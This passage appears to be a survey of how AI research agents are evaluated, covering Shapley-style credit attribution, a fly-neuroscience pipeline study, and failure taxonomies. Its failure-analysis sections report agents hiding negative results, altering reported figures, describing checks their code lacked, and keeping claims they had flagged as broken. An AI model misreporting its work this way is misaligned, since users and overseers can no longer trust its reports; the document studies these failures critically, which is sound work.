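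Which component matters most can also depend on the evaluator's score. Lu and colleagues tested a team of medical agents by replacing the model behind one agent at a time. Replacing the Specialist agent's model slightly reduced diagnostic accuracy but gave the largest improvement in medical ethics. Similarly, a research agent's bottleneck for getting the right estimate could differ from its bottleneck for writing a paper that referees accept.

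### The cost of testing every combination

The number of combinations doubles with each added module. Four modules have 16 combinations, seven have 128 and ten have 1,024. At ResearchFlow-Eval's limit of 72 hours per project, running all 128 combinations of its seven stages one after another on a single project could take 9,216 hours, or 384 days. Changing one stage at a time requires running only the original system and seven variants, which would take at most 24 days. Either approach would also need several projects and repeated runs to separate real differences from luck.

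Random sampling can reduce the computation required. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) estimates the Shapley values of an agent's tools by giving the agent different subsets of them and comparing its responses. Lu and colleagues found that changing one agent at a time usually gave rankings similar to those from Shapley values, using 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens.

This shortcut fails when components duplicate each other's work. One of the office teams had two agents with the same role. Both seemed unimportant because removing either one changed little while the other could take over, but their Shapley values showed that they mattered in smaller teams. A developer testing a research agent with two search tools could underestimate both tools for the same reason.

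Asking a language model to predict what would happen without a given agent would take even less compute. On the planning tasks, these predictions disagreed with reruns in 30% to 52% of cases. The models tended to predict success where the team failed without the agent, and GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5 mini.

### Estimating credit from one trajectory

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) avoids reruns by analyzing a single trajectory. For each rubric item that contributes to the final score, a language model traces the relevant content back through the agents' messages, noting which agent introduced, passed on or changed it. The method then finds the smallest groups of agents whose contributions were enough to satisfy the item, and divides the item's points among their members by the Shapley rule. The result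 is called the Semantic Shapley Value.

One example has five agents. A supplies a background fact, B finds the key evidence, C rephrases B's evidence, D summarizes the material from A and B, and E uses B's original evidence to write the sentence that earns the points. Only B and E were necessary, so each gets half the credit. The other three get none, including C, whose rephrasing appears in the trajectory but wasn't needed for the answer.

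The rule also handles duplicated work. Suppose B and C had each found the evidence independently and E could have used either version. B, C and E can join the team in six orders. E completes the first sufficient group in four of them, and B and C each do so in one. E therefore gets two thirds of the points, and B and C get one sixth each. If B and C were instead scored by removing each one alone, both would get zero, because the other would still supply the evidence.

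Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 50 medical questions with teams of three agents. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.814 with those from exact Shapley values (1 means identical rankings). It needed an average of 13.7 model calls per question, compared with 95.9 to test every combination. Removing one agent at a time took 54.8 calls and reached a correlation of 0.575.

These conditions were favorable, partly because the researchers excluded rubric items on which the judge gave inconsistent results. The three agents also worked on separate parts of each question, and the researchers combined their answers afterwards, so no agent could mislead another. In a research project, by contrast, later stages build on earlier ones, and a change in the design can alter everything that follows.

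A second experiment used four workflows in which agents played different roles, such as meeting summarization and numerical reasoning. The researchers corrupted each agent's output and measured how far the final score fell. The rank correlation between these drops and the Semantic Shapley Values averaged 0.868 for medium and strong corruption, and 0.612 for weak corruption. The method can therefore often identify agents whose failure would seriously damage the result, but it missed some that contributed little content yet had enough control over the workflow to ruin it.

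The language model's diagram of who used what is also open to dispute. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a trajectory has no single correct diagram. In their tests, different models drew different diagrams, although the resulting credits were similar.

A more basic problem for finding a bottleneck is that one trajectory contains only the work the agents did. If the search for the class-size paper misses *Maimonides' Rule Redux*, the trajectory has no message about the manipulated enrollment figures to trace. The method can divide credit for the finished paper among the agents, but estimating what a better search would have added still requires running the project again with the missing study.

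## Stage results compared with complete runs

Researchers can learn how stages affect a final result by testing agents on each stage of a project separately and on the whole project. Kai Horstmann and colleagues did this with a seven-stage biology project in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, published in June 2026. They then used gold inputs to find out which stages were limiting the final result.

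### Seven stages of a fly experiment

The project uses optogenetics, a technique for altering the activity of chosen neurons with light. In each video, about ten fruit flies walk around a circular arena while a light comes on ten times. The scientists want to know whether the light changes the flies' stance duration, the time a leg stays on the ground during a step. They compare ten genetic lines of flies, in which the light affects different neurons, with a control group. They have four videos of each line and four of the controls, 44 in total.

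For each stage, the agent has to write code that works on data it has not seen. It usually develops the code on three of the 44 videos, and the evaluators then run it on the full set. The table shows how many of three trials each agent passed when it worked on one stage alone. Claude Opus 4.6 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and GPT-5.4 ran in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent.

| Stage | What the code must do | What counts as a pass | Claude | GPT-5.4 |
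|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Body tracking** | Follow each fly's position and identity | At least as accurate as the scientists' tracker | 0 | 0 |
| **Registration** | Convert pixels to millimeters and repair gaps | Errors within small fixed tolerances | 2 | 3 |
| **Keypoint tracking** | Locate 21 points on each fly's body | At most 1.5 times the error of the scientists' model | 3 | 3 |
| **Feature computation** | Calculate speeds and other measures from given equations | Almost identical to the scientists' values | 3 | 3 |
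| **Walking classification** | Identify when each fly is walking | At least 95% of the scientists' accuracy | 3 | 2 |
| **Gait segmentation** | Identify when each leg is on the ground | Matches the scientists' labels at least 95% as well as those labels match human annotations | 0 | 0 |
| **Statistical comparison** | Test whether the light changed stance duration | Every significance result correct for all ten lines | 3 | 1 |

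Both agents failed every trial of body tracking and gait segmentation, but by very different margins. On a scale where 1.0 is a pass, both scored about 0.02 for tracking, with roughly 50 times the error rate of the scientists' tracker. GPT-5.4 scored 0.93 for gait segmentation and would have passed all three trials with twice the tolerance.

Tracking was probably so difficult partly because the agents had no correct examples and no measure of success to optimize. In six of the eight tracking trials with more than one version of the code, the agent submitted a version worse than an earlier one. Keypoint tracking, by contrast, came with labeled images and a target error, and agents submitted their best version in nine of the 11 trials with more than one version.

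### The last stage in complete runs

Horstmann and colleagues used two prompts for the complete run, each with a limit of 24 hours. The minimal prompt supplied the videos, some labeled training data and the final question, but did not divide the work into stages. The maximal prompt also included detailed instructions for every stage. Each agent had three trials with each prompt, and none of the 12 runs passed.

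The researchers then ran the code from the maximal runs on gold inputs. In one test, they replaced only the body tracking. In another, they gave the last stage correct outputs from all the earlier stages. The table shows the average score on the statistical comparison, with the number of passes in brackets.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Last stage alone** | 1.00 (3 of 3) | 0.73 (1 of 3) |
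| **Complete run, minimal prompt** | 0.47 (0 of 3) | 0.23 (0 of 3) |
| **Complete run, maximal prompt** | 0.47 (0 of 3) | 0.30 (0 of 3) |
| **Maximal prompt, gold body tracking** | 0.53 (0 of 3) | 0.33 (0 of 3) |
| **Maximal prompt, all earlier stages gold** | 0.93 (2 of 3) | 0.83 (1 of 3) |

For each of ten fly lines, the agent must determine whether the effect is significant at each of three thresholds, for both slow and fast walking. The score is the share of lines for which it gets all six results right. A score of 0.47 overstates how much of the analysis worked. In the 12 complete runs, the agents identified only one of 48 real effects. That total seems to imply four lines with an effect in each run. If so, a script that reported no effect for every line would score 0.6, more than either agent averaged in complete runs.

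Claude's perfect score on the last stage alone shows that it can do the statistics when the data are correct. Its drop to 0.47 could come from bad data, worse statistical code, or both. Running the same statistical code on gold data from all the earlier stages raised the score to 0.93, so bad data caused most of the drop. Horstmann and colleagues plausibly attribute the remaining 0.07 to weaknesses in the code, but the published mean and standard deviation imply that the whole difference comes from one run that got two lines wrong.

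For GPT-5.4, the researchers attribute the drop to bad data alone, since its score with gold data (0.83) is similar to its score on the last stage alone (0.73). The 0.73 is a rough estimate, because it appears to be the average of only three trials (1.0, 0.9 and 0.3), and the one poor trial accounts for most of the shortfall from 1.0.

### Why gold tracking did not rescue the result

Gold body tracking raised the final score by only 0.07 for Claude and 0.03 for GPT-5.4, and no run passed. A developer looking at the stage scores would probably have fixed body tracking first, because it had by far the lowest score of any stage and all the later measurements of the flies depend on it.

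The agents' gait segmentation was still wrong with gold tracking. Claude scored 0.25 on that stage and GPT-5.4 scored 0.30, both lower than when they did the stage in isolation (0.45 and 0.93). The last stage calculates stance durations from the gait labels, so gold tracking does not help much if the labels are wrong about when a fly's feet touch the ground.

Body tracking may still be important. Its errors are so large that they would probably ruin the result even if every other stage were perfect. The researchers did not test this, which would require gold inputs everywhere except in tracking. When two stages are each bad enough to spoil the result, fixing either one alone gains almost nothing, so a search for a single bottleneck can miss both.

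The test with gold outputs for all earlier stages also does not show which of those stages matters most, because it replaces all their outputs at once. Gait segmentation is a good candidate because the last stage uses its labels directly. But gold gait labels would also remove most of the effects of earlier mistakes, so a large gain from them would not show that the agents' gait code was the main problem.

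Researchers added the gold tracking data to finished code, so the small gain measures only how much better data would help these particular programs. An agent that had correct tracking data while writing the later stages might have noticed other mistakes and written better code, so a better tracker at the start of the project might have helped more.

### Stages that got worse in the complete run

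Bad inputs can't explain all the failures. Horstmann and colleagues scored three stages of the maximal runs independently of the agents' earlier outputs. For example, they tested the keypoint models on a separate set of labeled images, so poor body tracking could not lower the score. The agents still passed far fewer trials than when they worked on the same stages alone:

| Trials passed, out of three | Claude, alone | Claude, complete run | GPT-5.4, alone | GPT-5.4, complete run |
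|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Registration** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **Keypoint tracking** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| **Walking classification** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Together, the agents passed 16 of 18 trials in isolation and five of 18 in complete runs. Multiplying isolated success rates would therefore overestimate the success of a complete run here, even before considering how errors spread from one stage to the next.

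Many of the failures were basic formatting errors. Nearly half of the model files for keypoint tracking and walking classification did not follow the interface that the prompt specified, so the evaluators could not test them. Agents working on one stage alone had the same instructions, and the researchers saw no such errors in their work.

Formatting errors make the stage scores hard to interpret. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.12 for walking classification in complete runs, and the standard deviation shows that this came from one score of about 3.4 and two zeros. The zeros probably came from files that the evaluators could not load. The one classifier they could test scored much higher than GPT-5.4's average when it worked on that stage in isolation (1.17). An agent's own program might also be able to use a file that the evaluators can't load. The agent would then get zero for the stage even though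 the error didn't affect its final result.

The agents also chose simpler methods in complete runs. Claude trained its keypoint models for fewer passes through the data. GPT-5.4 left out data augmentation, which creates varied copies of the training images, although it had used it in every isolated trial of keypoint tracking. The walking classifiers did not use measures of movement over short time windows, which every classifier in the isolated trials had used.

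Horstmann and colleagues attribute these changes to lapses of attention and effort. They suggest the agents have trouble managing long tasks and finding the relevant details in long instructions, even when the work is already divided into stages.

The agents' resource use supports the idea that they put less effort into each stage in complete runs. Claude generated about 197,000 output tokens across the seven separate stages, but only 89,000 in an average complete run with the maximal prompt. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 184,000 and 70,000. Some of this reduction is legitimate, because an agent working on the whole project has to set up its tools and explore the data only once. But neither agent was short of time, since Claude's complete runs took an average of five of the 24 available hours and GPT-5.4's took one.

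The evidence is weaker on why the agents did less. They may have lost track of the instructions or decided that a rough version of each stage was good enough. A useful test would give an agent the instructions for one stage at a time, with a fresh context but access to its own earlier files. If the formatting errors disappeared, long instructions would be the likely cause.

With the minimal prompt, the agents also had to work out the stages. They combined or replaced most stages, and only body tracking and the statistical comparison appeared in every run. The run that combined the most stages got just one line right. Horstmann and colleagues conclude that dividing up the work is not the main difficulty, because agents did no better on the final result when the prompt told them what the stages were. But all the scores were so low that a real benefit might not have shown.

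Long runs also gave the agents more opportunities to misjudge their own work. In one, Claude stopped a training program after 11 minutes because it had misread a measure of processor use and thought the program had been running for 7.6 hours. In another, a bug left GPT-5.4's cropped images of flies visibly tilted. The agent looked at an image, attributed the tilt to the flies' wings, and applied a correction that didn't help. It then judged the images acceptable and went on to train its model.

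### One pipeline and three trials

Three trials per setting can reveal large differences but cannot measure success rates precisely. An agent that fails all three trials could still have a true success rate as high as 63% (one-sided 95% upper limit). All 12 complete runs failed, which lowers the limit to about 22%, but this figure combines two agents and two prompts.

Doubling the tolerance would leave 92% of the pass-or-fail verdicts unchanged, and halving it would leave 88% unchanged. No complete run would pass with either change.

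A more serious problem is that the final result has to match one scientific team's analysis. A second team could make different but reasonable choices about tracking or gait and get a different answer for a line close to a significance threshold. The researchers allow small differences in p-values, but they did not have other scientists carry out the whole analysis, so nobody knows how often a competent human would pass. Reference data can also be wrong. While designing the tests, the researchers found flipped coordinates in some of the reference registration and errors in feature definitions that had survived peer review.

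Horstmann and colleagues expect their findings to apply to other projects with many stages, large data sets and a need for high precision. That expectation seems reasonable for the formatting errors and the reduced effort, which have little to do with flies. The effect of gold tracking is more specific to this pipeline, because it depends on which other stages were failing.

### Good projects with weak components

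In other projects, agents succeed despite low scores on the component tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Scientific Discovery Evaluation, which tests models on both separate questions and whole projects. Its 1,125 questions cover 43 research tasks, such as predicting the product of a chemical reaction. Each of its eight projects draws on several of these tasks. In a project, the model proposes solutions, a program evaluates them, and the model uses the results to improve its proposals.

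One project is a search among 1.37 million palladium complexes, molecules in which other chemical groups surround a palladium atom. The goal is to find the complex with the highest polarizability, which measures how easily an electric field distorts its electrons. The model starts with 20 random complexes and their calculated properties. It proposes ten more in each round, for up to 20 rounds, and receives the results for every valid one.

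None of the models did well on questions about the properties of metal complexes. Yet GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all found the best complex in fewer than 100 proposals, whichever of the five random sets they started from. GPT-5-chat, which does not reason before answering, never found it.

Song and colleagues call this serendipity and suggest that recognizing a promising direction matters more than detailed chemical knowledge. Their suggestion is more convincing than the serendipity label, because a random search would have less than a 0.01% chance of finding the best complex in 100 attempts. The models were clearly learning from the results.

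The low component scores probably mattered little because the questions test a skill that no stage of the project requires. To answer them, models must predict properties such as oxidation states and redox potentials from a complex's structure, whereas in the project a program calculates the relevant properties. There are also only ten questions on the properties of metal complexes and eight on redox potentials.

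The opposite happened in retrosynthesis, which means working backwards from a molecule to ingredients a chemist can buy. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on 48 questions about it, many of which ask the model to choose among possible single steps. In the project, models had to plan complete routes to 100 difficult molecules. GPT-5 succeeded for 53, the older GPT-4o for 60, and the best conventional program for 83.

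Unlike answering a multiple-choice question, planning a route requires the model to write every molecule in a valid notation, use reactions that exist in a database, and keep an accurate list of the molecules it still needs to make. Only 29% of GPT-5's steps were valid, compared with 37% of GPT-4o's. Song and colleagues point out that GPT-5 is not necessarily worse at writing the notation in general, but it made more mistakes when the notation was part of a longer route. This resembles the formatting errors in the fly project. Each model attempted the set only once, so the difference between 53 and 60 could easily be chance, but the gap between GPT-5 and the best conventional program is too large for that.

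Models generally do better on projects when they score well on the related questions, but these two projects are exceptions. Song and colleagues make the stronger claim that outstanding results on a project require proficiency in all its component tasks, but their own search for palladium complexes is a counterexample. The comparison uses one search method and four models from 2025, and a different search method might change which skills matter.

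### Automated tests and human review

A component can also work correctly in a finished product that is not usable as it stands. *Research Update* (2025), from the independent AI evaluator METR, tested an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real programming tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the original developers' automated tests 38% of the time. Reviewers examined 15 of the agent's submissions, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that all 15 needed further work before the projects could accept them.

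METR calls the automated tests "algorithmic" evaluation and the review "holistic" evaluation, meaning that a person judges whether the work is usable. The reviewers checked each submission for five kinds of problem and accepted it only if it had none, so the result is not a holistic score.

All four submissions that passed the automated tests lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. One did not implement the main function correctly. Problems other than incorrect functionality were about as common in submissions that passed as in those that failed, although four passing submissions are too few to be sure. The reviewers estimated that making these four usable would take an average of 26 minutes each. The original developers took an average of 1.3 hours to do a task from scratch, so the agent's work could still save time.

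In a larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four people who maintain the software reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. The pull requests addressed 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

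The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Because human judgement of usability is this noisy, METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the benchmark's tests. On average, the models' adjusted approval rates were 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores.

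The follow-up's less severe result doesn't necessarily mean the models had improved. Its maintainers ignored missing tests, which were a problem in all four passing submissions from 2025. Its tasks were also much smaller. Human solutions changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study.

Some of the rejected changes had bugs or broke other code, while others were merely too long or did not follow the project's conventions. An agent might need better programming ability to avoid the bugs, but a clearer prompt could be enough to make it follow the conventions. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally receive the maintainer's comments and submit a corrected version.

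## Tracing failures through a complete research run

METR's reviewers read the code and so found problems that automated tests had missed. Evaluators can examine a whole research project in the same way. They let the agent finish without gold inputs, then compare its report with the code, logs and data from the run. This can reveal mistakes that a score for the final paper would not show, and it requires no repeat runs.

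### From 800 runs to 45 kinds of failure

AutoResearchEval, the benchmark in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, applies this method to 100 tasks from published papers in seven scientific fields. For most tasks, the agent is told what scientists knew before the paper and what remained unexplained, but not the paper's methods or findings. In one task, the agent must determine whether soil buried under volcanic ash can store enough carbon to offset the carbon dioxide from the eruption. Seventy tasks are open-ended like this one, and the other 30 have a measurable target.

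The researchers ran every task once with each of eight harness-model pairs, which produced 800 trajectories averaging 92 steps. Six models ran in Claude Code, GPT-5 mini ran in Codex, and Gemini 3.5 Flash ran in Google's Gemini CLI. Each run had six stages: planning, retrieval, execution, analysis, writing, and a review of the agent's own report.

To build a list of failures, experts read complete trajectories, noted whatever had gone wrong and grouped similar problems. They ended up with 45 patterns. Of these, 37 belong to the stage where the failure appears, and eight cross stages. Each pattern also belongs to one of four broad causes:

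| Cause | Share of recorded failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Scientific integrity and alignment** | 33.5% | Testing a model on data that guarantee success (execution); hiding negative results (writing) |
| **Grounding and faithfulness** | 31.0% | Describing a method that the code does not carry out (execution); drawing a conclusion that the experiment does not support (analysis) |
| **Cognitive depth and adaptability** | 27.6% | Ending the literature search too early (retrieval); finding a flaw and leaving it in place (review) |
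| **Engineering robustness** | 7.9% | Unstable calculations (execution); output files that nobody can open (cross-stage) |

### How the judge compares the evidence

An agent running Claude Opus 5 judges the trajectories. It receives the task, the full log, the report, and the final code and data, plus the correct answers and scoring program if they exist. It can search the log, open files and rerun small calculations. It first lists problems in its own words, with evidence for each. In a second pass, a model assigns each problem to one of the 45 patterns or to none.

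In one run, the agent reported that removing half of a neural network's connections reduced its energy use to about 596 picojoules. The results file listed 1,191.4 picojoules both before and after the change. The agent had halved the number when it wrote the report. In another run, the agent reported a check based on 30 items from one historical text and 14 from another, but the code contained no such check. An LLM judge that did not compare the report with the code had given that run full marks.

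The researchers tested the agent judge against human experts on 50 trajectories. The two agreed on whether a pattern was present 92.1% of the time, but much of this agreement could arise by chance because most patterns are absent from most runs. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The agent judge had a kappa of 0.75, which implies a chance agreement of about 68%. The three experts had a kappa of 0.85 with one another. Claude Opus 5 had a kappa of 0.53 when it read only the transcript, in a single call.

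The researchers attribute this gap to the agent judge's access to the files, which is plausible given cases like the energy figure. But the judge also had a detailed rubric and up to 90 turns, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of file access.

Agreement could also be lower on new runs, because the experts had refined the patterns using the same 50 trajectories. The published precision and recall imply that the judge found about ten patterns per run in this sample and the experts about 11. Across all 800 runs, the judge recorded almost 16 per run, so it may have been stricter on the full set than in the validation.

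### What the failure counts measure

The judge recorded 12,712 failures, counting each pattern at most once per run. The most common was "uncorrected self-awareness," in which the agent found a serious flaw in its own work but reported its conclusion unchanged. This appeared in 82.5% of the analyses. Overstated findings or hidden negative results appeared in 78.1%, and conclusions the method did not support in 77.5%.

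These totals depend partly on the judge's instructions. An automatic checker normally rejected an analysis that listed fewer than 28 problems, and the next attempt had to list at least five more. The minimum was lower for runs that left little to analyze, but the checker would probably still have rejected an honest account of a nearly flawless run. The checker also required at least three problems in the review stage. Since nearly all recorded review failures fall under four patterns, this rule alone would tend to make those patterns common.

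The researchers suggest that improving the review stage may bring the highest return because so many failures occur there, but a count of failures cannot establish that review is the bottleneck. Engineering faults, for example, make up only 7.9% of the recorded failures, but one can destroy an entire result. In one run, the agent carried out a competent chemistry study but left two pairs of brackets out of its results file. The scoring program could not read the file, so the study scored zero. Failures to deliver usable files or code occurred in 25.1% of the runs.

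### A flaw found and left in place

One agent tested whether a simple model could predict a building's heating and cooling needs better than a neural network. It downloaded real energy data, kept the later data for testing, and trained a neural network and two simpler models. In its abstract, the agent reported that the error of one of the simpler models was 22.4% lower than the network's.

The arithmetic was correct, but the network had barely learned anything. It explained only 7.6% of the variation in the test data, although the agent itself noted that more than 60% was typical. Outperforming this network was therefore very weak evidence that the simple model was good.

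The agent recognized this in its review, writing that "the central claim rests on a baseline that is almost certainly broken" and calling the main finding uninterpretable. It could have retrained the network or, with one line of code, compared the simple model with a forecast that repeats the last known value. It did neither and left the 22.4% in the abstract.

A good final score doesn't rule out this kind of failure. In another run, Claude Opus 4.8 estimated an energy difference of 2.0 kcal/mol between two mirror-image molecular arrangements, compared with exactly zero in a control. In its review, the model noted that the control would have given zero by construction and that individual estimates varied by about 9 kcal/mol. It still called the difference "robust" in its conclusion, and the run received the maximum score.

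The instructions may account for some of the 82.5%. The prompt for the open-ended tasks required every agent to reread its report as a skeptical reviewer and add a section naming its weakest point. It also called for a cautious conclusion if the evidence was weak, but it included no instruction to revise the report after the review. Some agents may have treated the review as the last item to deliver and left the rest of the report unchanged.

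### Where a fault appears and where it starts

The broken neural network could lower the scores for four stages. A grader could mark down execution because the training failed, analysis because the comparison was meaningless, writing because the abstract overstated the result, and review because the agent ignored its own criticism. Successful training might have removed most of these problems, so four low scores would not necessarily mean four separate weaknesses. Acting on the review would also have helped, because the agent could have withdrawn the claim even if the network stayed broken.

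A fault can also remain hidden until the final result. One agent compared weather forecasts from an AI model with those from a conventional system. After an error message, it corrected part of a formula but still divided by the number of latitudes (121) instead of the number of longitudes (240). This inflated every forecast error by 41%, so the agent reported an error of 37.9 meters for the AI model instead of about 26.9. Someone grading the analysis would see a wrong number in it, although the mistake came from a hurried repair to the code. The bug inflated both systems' errors equally, so it didn't affect the comparison between them. How much it matters depends on whether the final result is the size of the error or the ranking of the systems.

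Some faults originate outside the agent. In one AutoResearchEval task, the original paper measured prediction error, while the agent measured differences in technology use between small and larger firms. The judge attributed the failure to the planning stage, where it said the agent had chosen the wrong measure. But the task withheld the paper's results, so the agent may have chosen a reasonable way to study the question it received.

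Published papers can be ambiguous too. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) had agents try to reproduce astronomy studies. Of 13 papers from *Nature*, 11 left open at least one choice needed to get from the data to the published number. In a separate study of old stars near the center of the Milky Way, the researchers ran all 12 combinations of three such choices. Estimates of the stars' spread ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one combination gave approximately the published 2.7.

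The matching analysis used a small correction to the distance measurements. The agents had already found this correction in the paper but did not realize it affected the estimate until they saw the 12 results. A poor score for the final number could have led a developer to improve the search, even though it had found what the analysis needed.

Evaluators who score stages separately could ask graders to record the stage where each fault began and deduct for it only once. The scores would then depend on whether the graders could identify that stage correctly.

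### Whether one missing habit explains the failures

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* traces all three non-engineering causes, which cover 92.1% of the recorded failures, to the lack of a "metacognitive loop," in which an agent checks its work, revises it when it fails the check, and asks whether its method was sound. The building study fits this description very well.

The claim that agents fail because they don't habitually check and revise their work fits almost any mistake, since every mistake in a finished report is one that the agent either did not notice or did not correct. To be informative, the claim would have to predict which failures disappear when agents check and revise more.

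The categories also overlap. The researchers file the building study under "unremediated adversarial evidence," an analysis failure caused by poor integrity, but it also meets the definition of uncorrected self-awareness, a review failure caused by insufficient depth. The same behavior can therefore count toward two supposedly different causes. The researchers also trust labels in the depth category least, because these labels require judgements about an agent's reasoning. That category includes uncorrected self-awareness, the claim's most important evidence.

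The researchers attribute the deficit to the models because the same patterns recur in all eight harness-model pairs. But they never ran the same model in two harnesses, so they can't separate the model's effect from the harness's. The patterns could also come from instructions that the pairs share.

Their discussion suggests at least two problems. If an agent writes down a flaw but doesn't act on it, the harness could reject the report until the agent changes the result or the claim. That would not help an agent that never thought of a second hypothesis, because its trajectory would contain nothing to flag. These problems would need different fixes, even if both count as failures of the same loop.

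*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for such claims. To show that something in an agent's history caused a failure, researchers should change it and continue the run from the same point, or use an estimation method validated against such tests. AutoResearchEval classifies failures without making these changes, and its researchers leave open whether a better harness could fix the problem.

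### How agents use evidence

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. The researchers ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation, while others required agents to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify unknown ions in a solution. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, each with two simple harnesses.

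Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned 626 trajectories into diagrams by labeling hypotheses, tests, evidence and judgements and drawing links between them. Evidence with no link to a later judgement or hypothesis counted as ignored. Agents ignored some evidence in 68% of the trajectories, and revised a hypothesis in response to contrary evidence in only 26%.

One agent had to identify a molecule from its spectra. It proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum, which showed six hydrogen atoms at a position where the measured spectrum showed three. The agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." It then dismissed the discrepancy as an error in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer.

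This resembles the building study, but how often agents ignore evidence does not predict overall success well. Ignored evidence was most common in the procedural tasks (82%), where agents performed best, and least common in the hypothesis-driven tasks (60%). Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best-performing model, ignored evidence in 81% of its trajectories, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. Claude also used more tools, so it had more results to leave unused. Revision matched performance more closely. Claude revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 41% of its trajectories, compared with 13% for GPT-OSS-120B.

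The 68% could also be too high. The labeling model had instructions to omit uncertain links, and each omission can make evidence look ignored. The model worked through short sections of each trajectory, so it may have missed cases where the agent used evidence much later.

Three experts checked the labels on 25 trajectories and agreed with the model 95.7% of the time. They agreed with one another 92.6% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.067 because nearly all their verdicts were "correct," which made the agreement expected by chance very high. The researchers therefore also report a kappa of 0.853, calculated with chance agreement set at 50%. Neither figure shows whether the model missed links, because the experts appear to have judged mainly the labels and links it proposed.

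Ríos-García and colleagues also modeled what predicts success. Reasoning ability, measured with separate test questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, and the choice of harness for 1.5%. They conclude that better harnesses alone cannot repair the failures. But neither harness included planning or multiple agents, so the 1.5% is weak evidence about how much a harness that forces an agent to revise its work would matter.

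As an intervention, the researchers started new runs from part of an earlier trajectory, either successful or failed. In procedural tasks, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to raise the success rate. In hypothesis-driven tasks and in planning chemical syntheses, agents improved only when they received all but the last one or two steps.

This is good evidence that a promising start isn't enough for the harder tasks. It is weaker evidence about the habit of revising, because the borrowed steps changed the agent's information, actions and reasoning at once. A nearly complete trajectory may also contain most of the answer.

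### How well automated judges find the decisive error

If a model could reliably find the step that made a run fail, developers could trace failures with little human labor. Researchers call this task automated failure attribution, but papers can differ on which step to look for. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) looks for the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. *FALAT* (2026) looks for an error whose correction would rescue the result. In the class-size project, the earliest error might be a poor choice of enrollment data, but a later check of the data could still save the paper.

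A failed run may also contain several decisive errors, or none. The method in *SIRCA* (2026) returns a set of steps, and needs an extra stage to pick one for benchmarks that require a single answer. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) studied tasks scored by the final state of a database, and used replays to look for the first action that made success impossible. Most failures had no such action, because the agent had left out something necessary. Missing *Maimonides' Rule Redux* in a literature search is a similar omission.

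Even when a failure has a single cause, the cause is harder to find if the symptom appears much later. On *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for tracing faults in data, GPT-5 found 88% of causes one link away from the symptom but only 67% of those three links away. GPT-4o mini fell from 38% to 6%. Most of its wrong answers lay between the cause and the symptom, so it had traced in the right direction but stopped too soon. A judge with this tendency would blame a later stage of a research run for a mistake made in an earlier one.

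High accuracy on such benchmarks can come from shortcuts. The benchmark Who&When Pro has 12,326 failed runs, made by inserting an error into successful runs and keeping those that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). This gives each failure a known cause, but the insertion can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of the benchmark, the agent's written reasoning always stopped after the error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning located the error 99.7% of the time.

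Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, avoid labels altogether. Their benchmark simulates the back office of an online store, where agents handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock. A model reads a failed run, chooses one step and proposes a different action. The evaluators restore the exact state before that step, make the change and let the original agent continue five times. They also continue five times from the agent's original action, as a placebo, because the agent might succeed on a second try anyway. The score is the difference:

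causal repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

If four of five continuations succeed with the new action and one of five with the original, the causal repair is 80 − 20 = 60 percentage points.

Thirteen models diagnosed 62 failures in runs that averaged 66 steps. Grok 4.7 had the highest average repair, at 51.3 points, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Every model failed to repair the same five failures. Forcing a strong model to change the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points, so simply attributing a failure to the end of the run did not work well here.

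The best models can therefore often find a useful place to intervene. Canale and Soulis point out that this may not be where the failure began, since a later action can sometimes undo an early mistake. The failures they studied also came from small models in a simulated store with exact rules for success. Research projects rarely have such clear rules, and changing one action may not fix a bad design.

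Replaying research runs would also take a long time. With AutoResearchEval's limit of four hours per run, diagnosing one failure with ten continuations from an early step could take up to 40 hours. Testing the claim about checking and revising would take much less time, because the replay could start after the agent's review. Evaluators could tell some copies of the agent to correct either the result or the claim, and let others continue with the original instructions. In the building study, they would see whether the agent retrained the network, withdrew the 22.4% figure, or left both as they were.

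## Where frontier and open-weight models differ

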